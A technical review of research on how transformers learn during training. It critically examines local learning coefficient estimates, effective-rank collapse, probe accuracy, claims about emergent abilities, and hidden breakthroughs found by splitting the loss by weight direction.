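The definition of the LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. During training they usually aren't, and Wang and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to check whether they are. They also can't verify their estimates for transformers, because the true values are unknown. They trust which of two estimates is larger more than the values themselves.

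Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable throughout training if the pull toward the current weights was strong enough. They acknowledge that theory doesn't explain this, and suggest the estimator may give the LLC of a different loss surface that has a critical point at the current weights. But a strong pull keeps the chain from moving far, which would make almost any estimate stable, so stability alone doesn't show that the estimator measures what it should.

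The assumption is more plausible on a plateau in the loss, for example near the almost stationary solutions in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. But a point with almost no gradient can also be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* finds signs that a network escapes a saddle as it learns to predict line breaks. The loss surface temporarily has a direction with negative curvature while a representation of the character count forms. Removing this representation has no effect early in training but raises the loss more and more as the representation forms.

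Such a direction distorts the estimate. For a loss of −aw², the formula gives

λ̂ = −a nβ / (γ − 2a nβ),

provided the pull is strong enough to keep the chain from escaping. With the language model's settings and a = 1, this is −0.38, while an upward direction with the same curvature adds 0.15. The estimate could therefore rise by about 0.5 simply because a downhill direction has turned into an uphill one. That might still be a good sign of a transition, but it would not be the change in degeneracy that the theory describes. The problem is greatest during abrupt changes, when researchers most want to know what the network is doing.

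### What depends on the analyst

Hoogland and colleagues found that, for the regression model, neither the batch size nor the amount of data, once large enough, had much effect on the estimates. The theory requires independent samples, whereas the training loss uses overlapping stretches of the same sequence. Correcting the loss for this kept the checkpoints in the same order and barely changed the values, except at the last checkpoint. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so after choosing them at final checkpoints, the researchers tested them on a selection of earlier ones.

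The stage boundaries depend on four further choices: how closely to space the checkpoints, how much to smooth the curve, whether to measure the slope against training steps or their logarithm, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. Once these are fixed, an algorithm finds the boundaries without human judgement.

Some boundaries are more robust to these choices than others. The LLC switches from rising to falling between LM2 and LM3 and between LR2 and LR3, and from falling to rising between LM3 and LM4 and between LR4 and LR5. At these four boundaries, the slope passes through zero on either time axis. At the other four, the LLC keeps moving in the same direction and the curve only flattens, so a stricter threshold could remove the boundary. One of these is the boundary between LM1 and LM2, which has some of the best independent support.

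### Matching in time and matching in cause

Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into stages before searching for structural changes, so some matches would be likely even if the LLC had no special connection to structure. Many things change during training, and a stage lasting tens of thousands of steps will contain some of them. The match is more convincing where a separate measurement changes direction at the boundary itself, as the comparison with token frequencies does at the end of LM1. Choosing the measurements in advance and applying them to a new kind of network would be a stricter test.

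The researchers also leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse. A new circuit changes how the loss depends on the weights, so it could change the LLC even if the LLC had no influence on how the circuit formed. Chen and colleagues used a penalty to intervene on syntactic attention in BERT, but none of the transformer experiments here intervenes on degeneracy in that way.

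Researchers have so far compared the LLC mainly with predictions, attention patterns and weights, which don't show when a world state becomes decodable. The regression model would be convenient for testing this because the hidden vector t is known for every sequence. Researchers could probe for t at each checkpoint and compare the onset with the stage boundaries. If t became decodable at the start of LR2, the loss curve would mark the onset about as well as the LLC. The LLC would have a clear advantage only if a world state formed at a boundary that the loss doesn't show.

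## Eight algorithmic tasks measured with probes, effective rank and the LLC

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026; later retitled *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*) compares the LLC with decodability, measured with probes, in networks that learn arithmetic and simple list operations. Billa, an independent researcher, also measured accuracy and the spread of the hidden vectors on the same training runs. Billa concludes that the representation changes before the ability appears. The dates for the harder tasks do come in this order, but the study's measurement method would produce much of that order anyway.

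### Twenty-four combinations in one run

Each training example is a short line such as "ADD 23 45 = 68". Every character is a token, and only the characters of the answer count toward the loss. The eight tasks are copying, reversing, sorting, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Each task has three levels, which for addition run from one-digit to three-digit numbers. Every network trains on all 24 combinations of task and level together, using new random examples.

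Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, and saved up to 256 checkpoints per run, every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. A network counts as having acquired a combination if it gets at least 50% of 1,000 test answers entirely right at three checkpoints in a row, and the first of the three is the step of acquisition. The networks acquired 142 of the 144 combinations. The table gives the step of acquisition for the hardest level of five tasks.

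| Task | 405K parameters | 7.4M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 8 tokens | 700 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Sort 8 numbers | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Add three-digit numbers | 7,500 | 6,900 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 8,100 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Multiply two-digit numbers | Never | 56,000 | 43,000 | Never |

Billa classifies addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard and the other five tasks as easy. Some of the training steps recorded for easy tasks mean little, because a network can reach 50% accuracy by guessing. Parity has only two answers, and when a network compares random two-digit numbers, "less" and "greater" are each right about 49% of the time. The results for six-bit parity are therefore erratic, with step 900 recorded for the smallest network, 3,700 for the third smallest and 600 for the fifth smallest.

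### Effective rank and its early collapse

To measure the spread of the hidden vectors, Billa takes the final layer's activations on 200 examples of one task and arranges them as the rows of a matrix H. The singular values σ_i of this matrix measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank, called RankMe, is

RankMe(H) = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i), with s_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j.

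If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is k. If only two are nonzero and their ratio is 9 to 1, RankMe is about 1.4.

In every network, the effective rank collapses on all eight tasks within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovers. Averaged over five network sizes, its lowest value is 2.1 for modular arithmetic, 3.9 for addition and 5.3 for multiplication. The collapse is usually deepest in the layers nearest the output.

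In modular arithmetic, the representation falls to about two dimensions, but this low point is unlikely to be the finished representation. Billa suggests that the fall happens because a network can place the numbers on a circle. However, the fall comes thousands of steps before most of the networks can do the harder versions of the task, and the finished network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, which take up ten dimensions.

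A representation can also have a low effective rank without losing information. Fifty equal singular values give a RankMe of 50. Adding one value a hundred times larger lowers it to about 7, although the vectors still spread as much as before in the other fifty directions. The formula does not subtract the mean vector, so a large component shared by all the vectors can cause such a drop. The nearly parallel vectors that Gopalani and Hu found on loss plateaus may be an example of this.

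### Whether the collapse predicts anything

The smallest network acquired eight of the nine hard cases, all but two-digit multiplication, and in all eight the effective rank reached its minimum before acquisition. The minimum also came before acquisition in all nine hard cases for the next two networks by size, and in eight of nine for the two after that.

This order would appear even if the collapse had nothing to do with learning the tasks. All tasks share the collapse, and it is over by about step 1,000. The smallest network acquired its first hard combination at step 1,600, so any event confined to the first 1,000 steps would have preceded all eight. The exceptions in the larger networks fit this explanation, since they are probably single-digit multiplication, which those networks acquired at steps 900 and 500. Billa also searches for the minimum only in the first 10,000 steps, so the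 minimum automatically precedes any task acquired later than that.

Billa ran a better test, checking whether the lowest effective rank during the collapse predicts the order in which a network learns its tasks. The lowest rank correctly orders 93% of pairs that combine a hard task with an easy one, but only 52% of pairs of easy tasks, which is about chance. When two tasks swap places between network sizes, it predicts the swap in only 26% of cases. The recovery from the collapse is no more useful, because although effective rank recovers further before the network learns harder tasks, it also has more time to recover.

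In one version of the paper, Billa froze one layer of the smallest network, which has two layers, for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the layer nearest the output delayed the learning of addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the other layer made it 8,000 steps earlier. A six-layer network showed no such contrast. Unless other settings changed between versions of the paper, the timing may vary between runs by about as much as freezing shifted it. Using the same rule to date acquisition, two versions put the smallest network's acquisition of three-digit addition 12,000 steps apart, at step 19,500 and step 7,500.

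### Two descriptions of the LLC

The LLC, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low, did not precede acquisition in any of the 24 combinations in the smallest network. Billa originally described it as changing at the same time as behaviour. According to the text and results table in the current version, the LLC peaks near step 400 and then declines continuously, but according to a figure caption, it rises with accuracy.

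The reported dates support the LLC's early peak. The smallest network acquired every hard combination at or after step 1,600, when the LLC would already have been falling for more than 1,000 steps. The LLC could have risen along with accuracy only on the easiest tasks. Billa also found no distinct transition in the LLC curve, so there was no date to compare with acquisition. The zero out of 24 is therefore not evidence that the LLC and behaviour change together.

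This is a weaker test of the LLC than it seems, because one LLC curve covers the whole network while each combination supplies only one twenty-fourth of the training examples. The refined LLC of Wang and colleagues, which can measure the loss on chosen data, would be better suited to dating changes on a single task.

The LLC estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. Billa pulls the sampled weights toward the checkpoint with a strength of γ = 10,000, compared with 100 for Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Where the loss is flat, this gives the sampled weights a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.01, instead of 0.1. Billa's estimate therefore describes a much smaller neighbourhood of the checkpoint and depends more on curvature.

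### Probes for the answer

Billa also trained a linear probe on the final layer at each checkpoint to predict the correct output token, not a world state. A probe for hidden state might instead predict the carried digits in addition or the partial products in multiplication. The study shows when the answer becomes readable, but not when a network begins to encode these intermediate quantities.

In all eight tasks, the probe's accuracy was higher than the network's own before acquisition. Billa calls this hidden learning. The two accuracies use different units, however. The probe gets credit for each correct token, while the network gets credit only if the whole answer is right. In the smallest network, the probe for addition scored 0.75 and the network scored 0.43. If a network gets each of three digits right with a probability of 0.75, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer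 right with a probability of

0.75³ ≈ 0.42.

The network may therefore already have been using everything the probe could read. The same calculation does not explain the gap for sorting, so that gap is better evidence that the activations contain more information than the network can use in its output. A fairer test would compare the probe's accuracy with the network's own per-token accuracy at the same checkpoints, to see which starts to rise first.

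The probe scores also need to be compared with an untrained baseline, because probes on the smallest network scored 0.96 for comparisons, 0.87 for parity and 0.76 for sorting before any training. Spelling may partly explain the parity score. Five of the seven letters in "ODD" and "EVEN" can be predicted once the first letter of the word is known. If the score averages over all the letters, a probe that guesses the first letter at random and gets the rest right would score about 6/7, or 0.86.

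### How a metric can create a jump

The mismatch between single tokens and whole answers is also part of a wider dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and researchers reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly with size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, accuracy and exact match jump while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly with scale.

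*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let an underlying score grow with scale s as

z = a ln s + b,

and let a benchmark report 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular scale, although nothing about the model changes abruptly there. An exact-match score, like the one for whole maze paths, is less extreme but works similarly.

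However, some jumps may not be artefacts. Du and colleagues, whose reply is quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that some discontinuities remain. For example, runs with different random seeds can fall into two separate groups.

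This debate mostly compares models of different sizes, which may also differ in other ways. Billa compared two metrics within a single run. The average log-probability of the correct tokens passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed its threshold. In the smallest network, log-probability passed its midpoint at step 1,500 for two-digit multiplication, which that network never acquired.

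The midpoint comes very early in learning, however. A network that guesses uniformly among the 41 possible characters gives the correct one a log-probability of −ln 41, or −3.71. If the final value is close to zero, the midpoint is about −1.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16 per character and about 0.004 for a three-digit answer. Just learning that answers consist of digits raises the log-probability to −ln 10, or −2.30, which is 38% of the way to zero. Consistent with this, Billa reports that accuracy at the midpoint is typically between 0 and 15%.

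### The order changes with the threshold

The loss on a task is the negative of the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so these measurements also show how the collapse relates to the loss. For each definition of acquisition, the table gives the share of hard cases in which the effective rank reached its minimum before acquisition.

| Definition of acquisition | Typical accuracy at that point | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M |
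|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the gain in log-probability | 0–10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of the gain | 0–15% | 100% | 89% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 75% of the gain | 30–65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| 90% of the gain | 50–90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% accuracy | At least 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The loss had therefore always completed at least a quarter of its fall by the time the effective rank reached its lowest point. In the three larger networks, it had usually completed at least half by then. The effective rank collapses during the initial fall in the loss, not before it.

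Billa prefers the accuracy rule because a network at the midpoint cannot yet do the task. That is a reasonable definition of an ability, but finding that the representation changes before the network meets it does not show that the representation changes before the loss. The lead over log-probability would be shorter than the lead over accuracy, because the log-probability rule counts a task as learned earlier. Billa mistakenly argued the opposite in an earlier version of the paper.

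### Effective rank in Pythia

Billa then measured effective rank in three Pythia language models, using seven sets of prompts on subjects from grammar to logical deduction. In all three, the effective rank collapsed on every set within the first 128 training steps and then partly recovered. For six of the seven sets, the low points in Pythia-2.8B differed by 4 to 22% from those in the 160-million-parameter model. The collapse is therefore not specific to small networks that learn arithmetic.

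The evidence on timing is weaker. The first version of the paper covered Pythia-2.8B only between steps 50,000 and 80,000, and found no consistent signal that preceded particular abilities across the three models. Billa attributed this to the fact that ordinary text does not divide into separate tasks. Checkpoints from the start of training do not solve the problem of the shared collapse. If the effective rank reaches its minimum by step 128 and the model learns some kind of deduction at step 50,000, the "lead" of nearly 50,000 steps mainly shows that deduction is hard to learn.

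Two other studies find that geometry and performance change together. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (2025) reports that shifts in the curvature of the loss surface and the dimension of the representations coincide with rising syntactic and semantic accuracy. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* finds that a small transformer's one-dimensional representation of the number of characters in a line emerges as its line-break predictions become accurate. The character count is closer to a world state than the answers Billa probed, because the network has to track it to predict the break.

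### When decodable state and output move apart

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows the clearest separation between a probe and a model's answers. The probe ended up far more accurate than Pythia-1.4B itself at recovering pairings from the prompt. A difference in units cannot explain this gap, because each answer is a single token.

The gap still does not show that the model loses the information on the way to its output. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Z − 2. The logit for answer 1 is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. But that logit is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the logits still determine the correct answer.

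The study tested for such a loss of information by training one decoder on the model's final hidden state and another on its logits. On the final checkpoint's errors, it detected no advantage for the hidden state. But the hidden-state decoder was only 14% accurate and the logit decoder 18%, about the same as picking one of the six answers in the prompt at random, so the test could have missed a real loss.

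The researchers also pushed the model's activations toward the answer that the probe had decoded. This repaired about 2% of the errors early in training and 67% at the end. Much of this improvement may come from better probe predictions rather than from the later layers learning to use the information. In this model, the later layers could already respond to a strong enough signal early on. At step 8,000, pushing toward the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when pushing toward the probe's answer.

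Output can also get worse while the state stays decodable. Over 2,400 steps of further training on a coding reward, another language model's accuracy at recalling one of ten pairings fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe showed no clear trend. There is only limited evidence that the state was unchanged, because the refitted probes lost some accuracy in the study's comparison with a frozen probe.

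## Abrupt changes hidden in a smooth average loss

An abrupt change in a network barely changes the average loss if it affects only a small fraction of tokens. Suppose a language model suddenly gets 2 nats better at predicting 0.5% of tokens, such as the closing brackets in computer code. The probability it assigns to the correct token might jump from 10% to 74% in those cases, but the average loss falls by only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over 10,000 random tokens has a standard error of 0.02 nats, twice the size of the drop.

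Many such changes can add up to a smooth curve. If 100 different groups of tokens each go through one change, at even intervals over 10,000 steps, the aggregate loss falls by 1 nat and stays within 0.01 nats of a straight line. The same line would appear if every group improved steadily throughout, so researchers have to look at smaller groups of examples to tell the two cases apart. Chen and colleagues did this for the BERT models whose syntactic attention they had suppressed. They found consecutive breakthroughs while the average loss declined smoothly after an early sharp bend. A sudden change is visible in the average only if it affects many tokens, as the formation of induction heads does, or if several changes coincide.

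### Learning in discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a general model. They wanted to explain why the loss falls smoothly with model size, data and training time although some abilities appear suddenly. In their model, a network learns discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th quantum helps to predict a fraction

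p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

of all tokens, where α is a positive constant and the zeta function ζ makes the fractions add up to 1. If each token depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, the average loss after n quanta is

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

Learning each quantum produces a drop in the loss, but the drops shrink until the curve looks smooth. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss minus a falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps.

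Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 parity tasks. Each input identifies a task and contains 100 random bits, and the network must predict whether the number of ones in three positions is odd. The positions differ between tasks, and the task frequencies follow the formula with α = 0.4. A network that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Solving the tenth most common task therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.01 nats, and solving the hundredth lowers it by about 0.0004. By the timing rule, the hundredth task takes about 630 times as long to learn as the first. The 101st takes only 1.4% longer than the hundredth, so late drops overlap unless each is very brief.

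The results matched this description. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average fell smoothly. The experiment shows that abrupt learning on individual tasks can produce a smooth average loss, but the researchers built the data from separate tasks, so it doesn't show that ordinary text has the same structure.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) later measured how much averaging smooths out abrupt drops in loss. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of unequal frequency. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning).

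Minniti and colleagues also built tasks whose answer is 0 only if two parities are both 1. One parity is private to the task, and all the tasks share the other. A network that has learned only how common each answer is has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the private parity, it can predict the answer with certainty whenever that parity is 0, which is half the time. Otherwise the two answers are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. In the task they plot, the loss leveled off near this value and fell again when the network learned the shared parity, so the loss on even a single task can drop more than once.

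Networks can also skip the intermediate result. When questions about the combined answer were 1.1 times as common as questions about one of its parts, the network learned the part first, but when questions about the combined answer were five times as common, it mostly learned that answer first, apparently by computing it directly.

Minniti and colleagues came closest to language with a three-layer transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers as English words. They divided its learning into 13 components, each of which applied to a given prediction either fully or not at all. Three components grew almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others grew in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. The method did not force this growth to be sudden. But number names follow a short list of rules, and the researchers have not tried the method on ordinary text.

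### Tokens that depend on several skills

Ordinary text fits the simple version of the model less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of fully trained Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, and call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

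Gradual learning would explain the same data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that noise could have produced the sharp drops, since they had only one training run per model size. Repeated runs would help, but if the abrupt changes come at different steps in different runs, averaging over the runs could hide them in the same way as averaging over tokens.

If predicting a token depends on several skills that the network learns at different times, even that token's loss curve can be smooth. Separating the tokens is then not enough to reveal the abrupt changes.

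### Splitting the loss by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore uses a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to divide each token's loss a second time, by the direction in which the weights move.

1. At regular checkpoints, they find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), leaving out the directions they already have. They later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over training, because it probably reflects movement back and forth.
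2. For each token x and direction b, they estimate how much the movement along b between two checkpoints changed the token's loss:

   ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩ + a small correction for curvature.

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights θ moved along b.
3. They add up these changes over training to get a curve for each token and direction, called the projected loss.
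4. For each direction, they remove the tokens whose projected loss rose. A standard algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves and sets aside those that fit no group.

Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −3, and by 0.1 along another, where the slope is +2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and the second raises it by 0.2, so the token's actual loss falls by only 0.1 nats. A breakthrough in the projected loss is therefore a weaker finding than the 2-nat gain on closing brackets, because movement in other directions can cancel the improvement, and the model may not have become much better at predicting the tokens at that moment.

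### Finding the carry in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer with about 9.5 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They used 50 directions and 5,000 output digits from problems outside the training set. They knew which digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. To check whether any cluster isolated this skill, they measured the largest share of carries in a single cluster.

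They also counted the clusters with a hidden breakthrough. They dated each token's breakthrough using Chen and colleagues' rule for finding the sharpest bend in a curve. A cluster counts if its tokens' breakthroughs come, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the average loss has levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Largest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
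| Each token's actual loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Changes in that loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss changes split by single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Clustering on the actual loss separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying. With random digits, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a group in which the share of carries is 0.514 is close to random. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 73.6% of those that the algorithm assigned to any cluster.

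POLCA has more chances to find a pure cluster, because it produces a separate set for every direction and the table gives the best one. Luck still can't explain the result, because a cluster has at least 150 tokens, and the share of carries in random groups of that size would have a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. Random directions reached 0.902, so splitting the loss by direction seems to matter more for isolating the carry than the choice of directions.

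It is less clear that the network learned to carry in a hidden breakthrough. A network that can add two digits but hasn't learned when to carry has two almost equally likely answers for each tens or hundreds digit. Learning to carry would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.69 nats on two of the four output digits, or 0.35 nats averaged over all four. A sudden drop of that size would be plainly visible in the average loss. Any abrupt change after step 1,000 must be much smaller, or changes along other directions must offset it.

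The carry is a hidden variable like the world states in earlier experiments, since it appears in neither the question nor the answer. POLCA groups the examples in which the carry matters, but this doesn't show when a probe could first decode it from the activations. Fitting a probe at the same checkpoints would show whether the carry becomes decodable when the loss on those examples drops.

### Grammatical clusters in English

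Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with about 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions and examined 12,600 tokens. Since nobody knows the correct list of skills here, they judged the clusters by grammar. A program tagged each token and the three before it with parts of speech. For each of the four positions, it found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster. A cluster had a simple label if one or two tags were enough, and 22 of the 26 directions had at least one such cluster.

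The researchers refined these labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way for similar phrases in lists. Clustering on the actual loss found only one fairly simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

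These labels are evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary. They don't show that learning was abrupt, because grammatically similar tokens could also have similar gradual curves. The example plots contain sudden changes in projected loss, but Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how common hidden breakthroughs are for English.

### A sudden shift in generated text

Researchers can also look for abrupt changes in the text a model writes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. In five runs of 600 epochs, they found a shift around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. They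 report no abrupt change in the training and validation losses at that point, although both were still falling.

They also divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. They used a Poisson distribution as a baseline, which describes independent rare events and has a variance equal to its mean. During training, the ratio of variance to mean fell below 1 for correct words and rose toward 1 for misspelled ones. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganisation of the model's language.

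However, much of this pattern would appear even if the words were independent. If each word is correct with probability p, the number of correct words in 21 follows a binomial distribution, and the ratio is

21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p.

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the ratio for misspelled words rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The ratios therefore add little evidence beyond the observation that the model spelled more words correctly.

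The way the model generated text may also have made the shift look more sudden. By default, it always chose the most probable next character. If the probability of "o" after "y" rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while that of its closest rival falls from 0.32 to 0.30, the output switches to "o" even though the probabilities barely change. This is another way a metric can create a jump. The number of different correct words also grew less suddenly, rising fastest between about epochs 250 and 400. Hong and Hong measured only the output, so their results don't show whether a representation formed at the same time.

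### Changes after a probe has levelled off

Probe accuracy can also hide later changes, because it cannot rise much once it is near its maximum. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines 37 checkpoints of the public language model OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Linear probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy over the model's 16 layers was 0.73 at step 1,000, 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000.

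Much of this accuracy comes from vocabulary, since a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains scores 0.86 on these pairs. The early rise therefore mainly shows when the model began to separate two kinds of vocabulary.

To look for changes after step 4,000, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much was needed to push a probe's accuracy below 0.6. This critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which seems to show a large change that probe accuracy doesn't reflect.

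Most of the change in critical noise disappears after correcting for scale. If all activations shrink by half, the noise they can tolerate also halves, even though the two kinds of sentence remain equally well separated relative to the size of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same size at each checkpoint, the critical noise was nearly constant, at 13.8 and 15.0. The study therefore provides little evidence that the moral representation itself changed much after its accuracy levelled off.

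The corrected measure can still show differences that accuracy does not. After further training on different texts, three copies of the model had probe accuracies of 0.74 to 0.75. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" had a corrected critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. This difference is only marginally significant, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91 for the gap between this copy and the one trained on moral stories.

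### The case for gradual learning

The best evidence for gradual learning among these public checkpoints comes from a harder set of sentence pairs, in which the action stays the same and milder words determine its moral meaning, as in lying to protect a brother or lying to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of pairs and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of its contrasting words with the other three. A probe that merely recognised words would do badly on this test, and a classifier based on words alone reached only 0.60.

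The probes' accuracy rose from 0.55 before training to 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 at step 9,000, then stayed almost level until the last checkpoint. A single sudden event could not produce a rise spread over so many checkpoints. A separate probe for grammatical word order and agreement also improved gradually.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that features a model can learn from single words appear suddenly, while those that combine several words develop gradually. The contrast is less sharp than that, because accuracy on the single-word pairs also rose over several checkpoints, from 0.73 to 0.94.

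Gradual learning is also the simpler explanation for the Pythia tokens that improve at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues write that gradual scaling "seems typical" of large language models, and that a smooth underlying process might explain it better than many hidden quanta. In Farrugia-Roberts's small transformers, the loss and the error of a probe for the hidden state both fell smoothly, which also suggests gradual learning.

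But these curves are averages too. The OLMo accuracies combine many sentence pairs, each of which could become decodable suddenly at a different step. A defender of discrete learning can explain any smooth curve by assuming enough small quanta. To make the two views testable, researchers would have to say in advance how large a quantum is and how quickly a network learns it. They could then follow individual examples at more closely spaced checkpoints and see whether the changes become steeper or remain smooth.

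### How common hidden breakthroughs are

No study so far gives a general rate of hidden breakthroughs. The studies count different things, and none compares its results with curves known to contain only gradual change.

| Study | What it counts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Tasks or tokens whose loss drops at one point | Separate drops in parity tasks; most Pythia tokens improve at several sizes | No repeated Pythia runs to measure noise |
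| Minniti and colleagues | Drops in the loss on known parity tasks | Average drop 22.6 times as wide as the median task's | Calculated loss level for a half-solved task |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Clusters whose average breakthrough date is after step 1,000 | 35.5% in addition; no rate for English | 3.1% with random directions |
| Hong and Hong | A joint shift in several statistics of generated text | One shift, seen across five runs | Poisson baseline for word counts, not for abruptness |

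The parity results are the least likely to come from noise, because the researchers know each task and can calculate the value the loss should reach. But these tasks have discrete parts by design, so the results can't show how often learning is discrete on other tasks.

POLCA's dating rule could produce false breakthroughs from noise, because it assigns a date to any curve. For pure noise over 10,000 steps, the dates would average about step 5,000, so nearly every cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. Real loss curves have a large early drop that usually outweighs the noise, which fits the finding that 0% of clusters based on the actual loss counted as having one. Projected losses may be more prone to this error, because some directions contribute little to that early drop.

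A minority of tokens can also determine whether a cluster counts. If 80% of its tokens have their sharpest bend at step 500 and the bends of the other 20% average step 5,500, the mean is step 1,500, which is late enough for the cluster to count. The formula, as Kangaslahti and colleagues write it, finds the sharpest upward bend, which on a falling loss curve is the end of a drop. A drop that began before step 1,000 could therefore count as a later one.

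Neither of the alternative sets of directions fully addresses these problems. Random directions show how much the rate depends on the choice of direction, but they may miss real changes. Shuffling the checkpoints changes the order in which the method selects its directions but not when the loss changes occur. A stricter comparison would run the whole procedure on smooth artificial curves with the same overall fall and amount of noise as the real ones.

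Even if all the detected changes were real, 35.5% would be the share of clusters, not of skills, tokens or training time. One token can belong to clusters along several directions, so the same event may be counted more than once. The figure also comes from one small model that learned addition, and it fell to 3.1% when the researchers changed only the directions.
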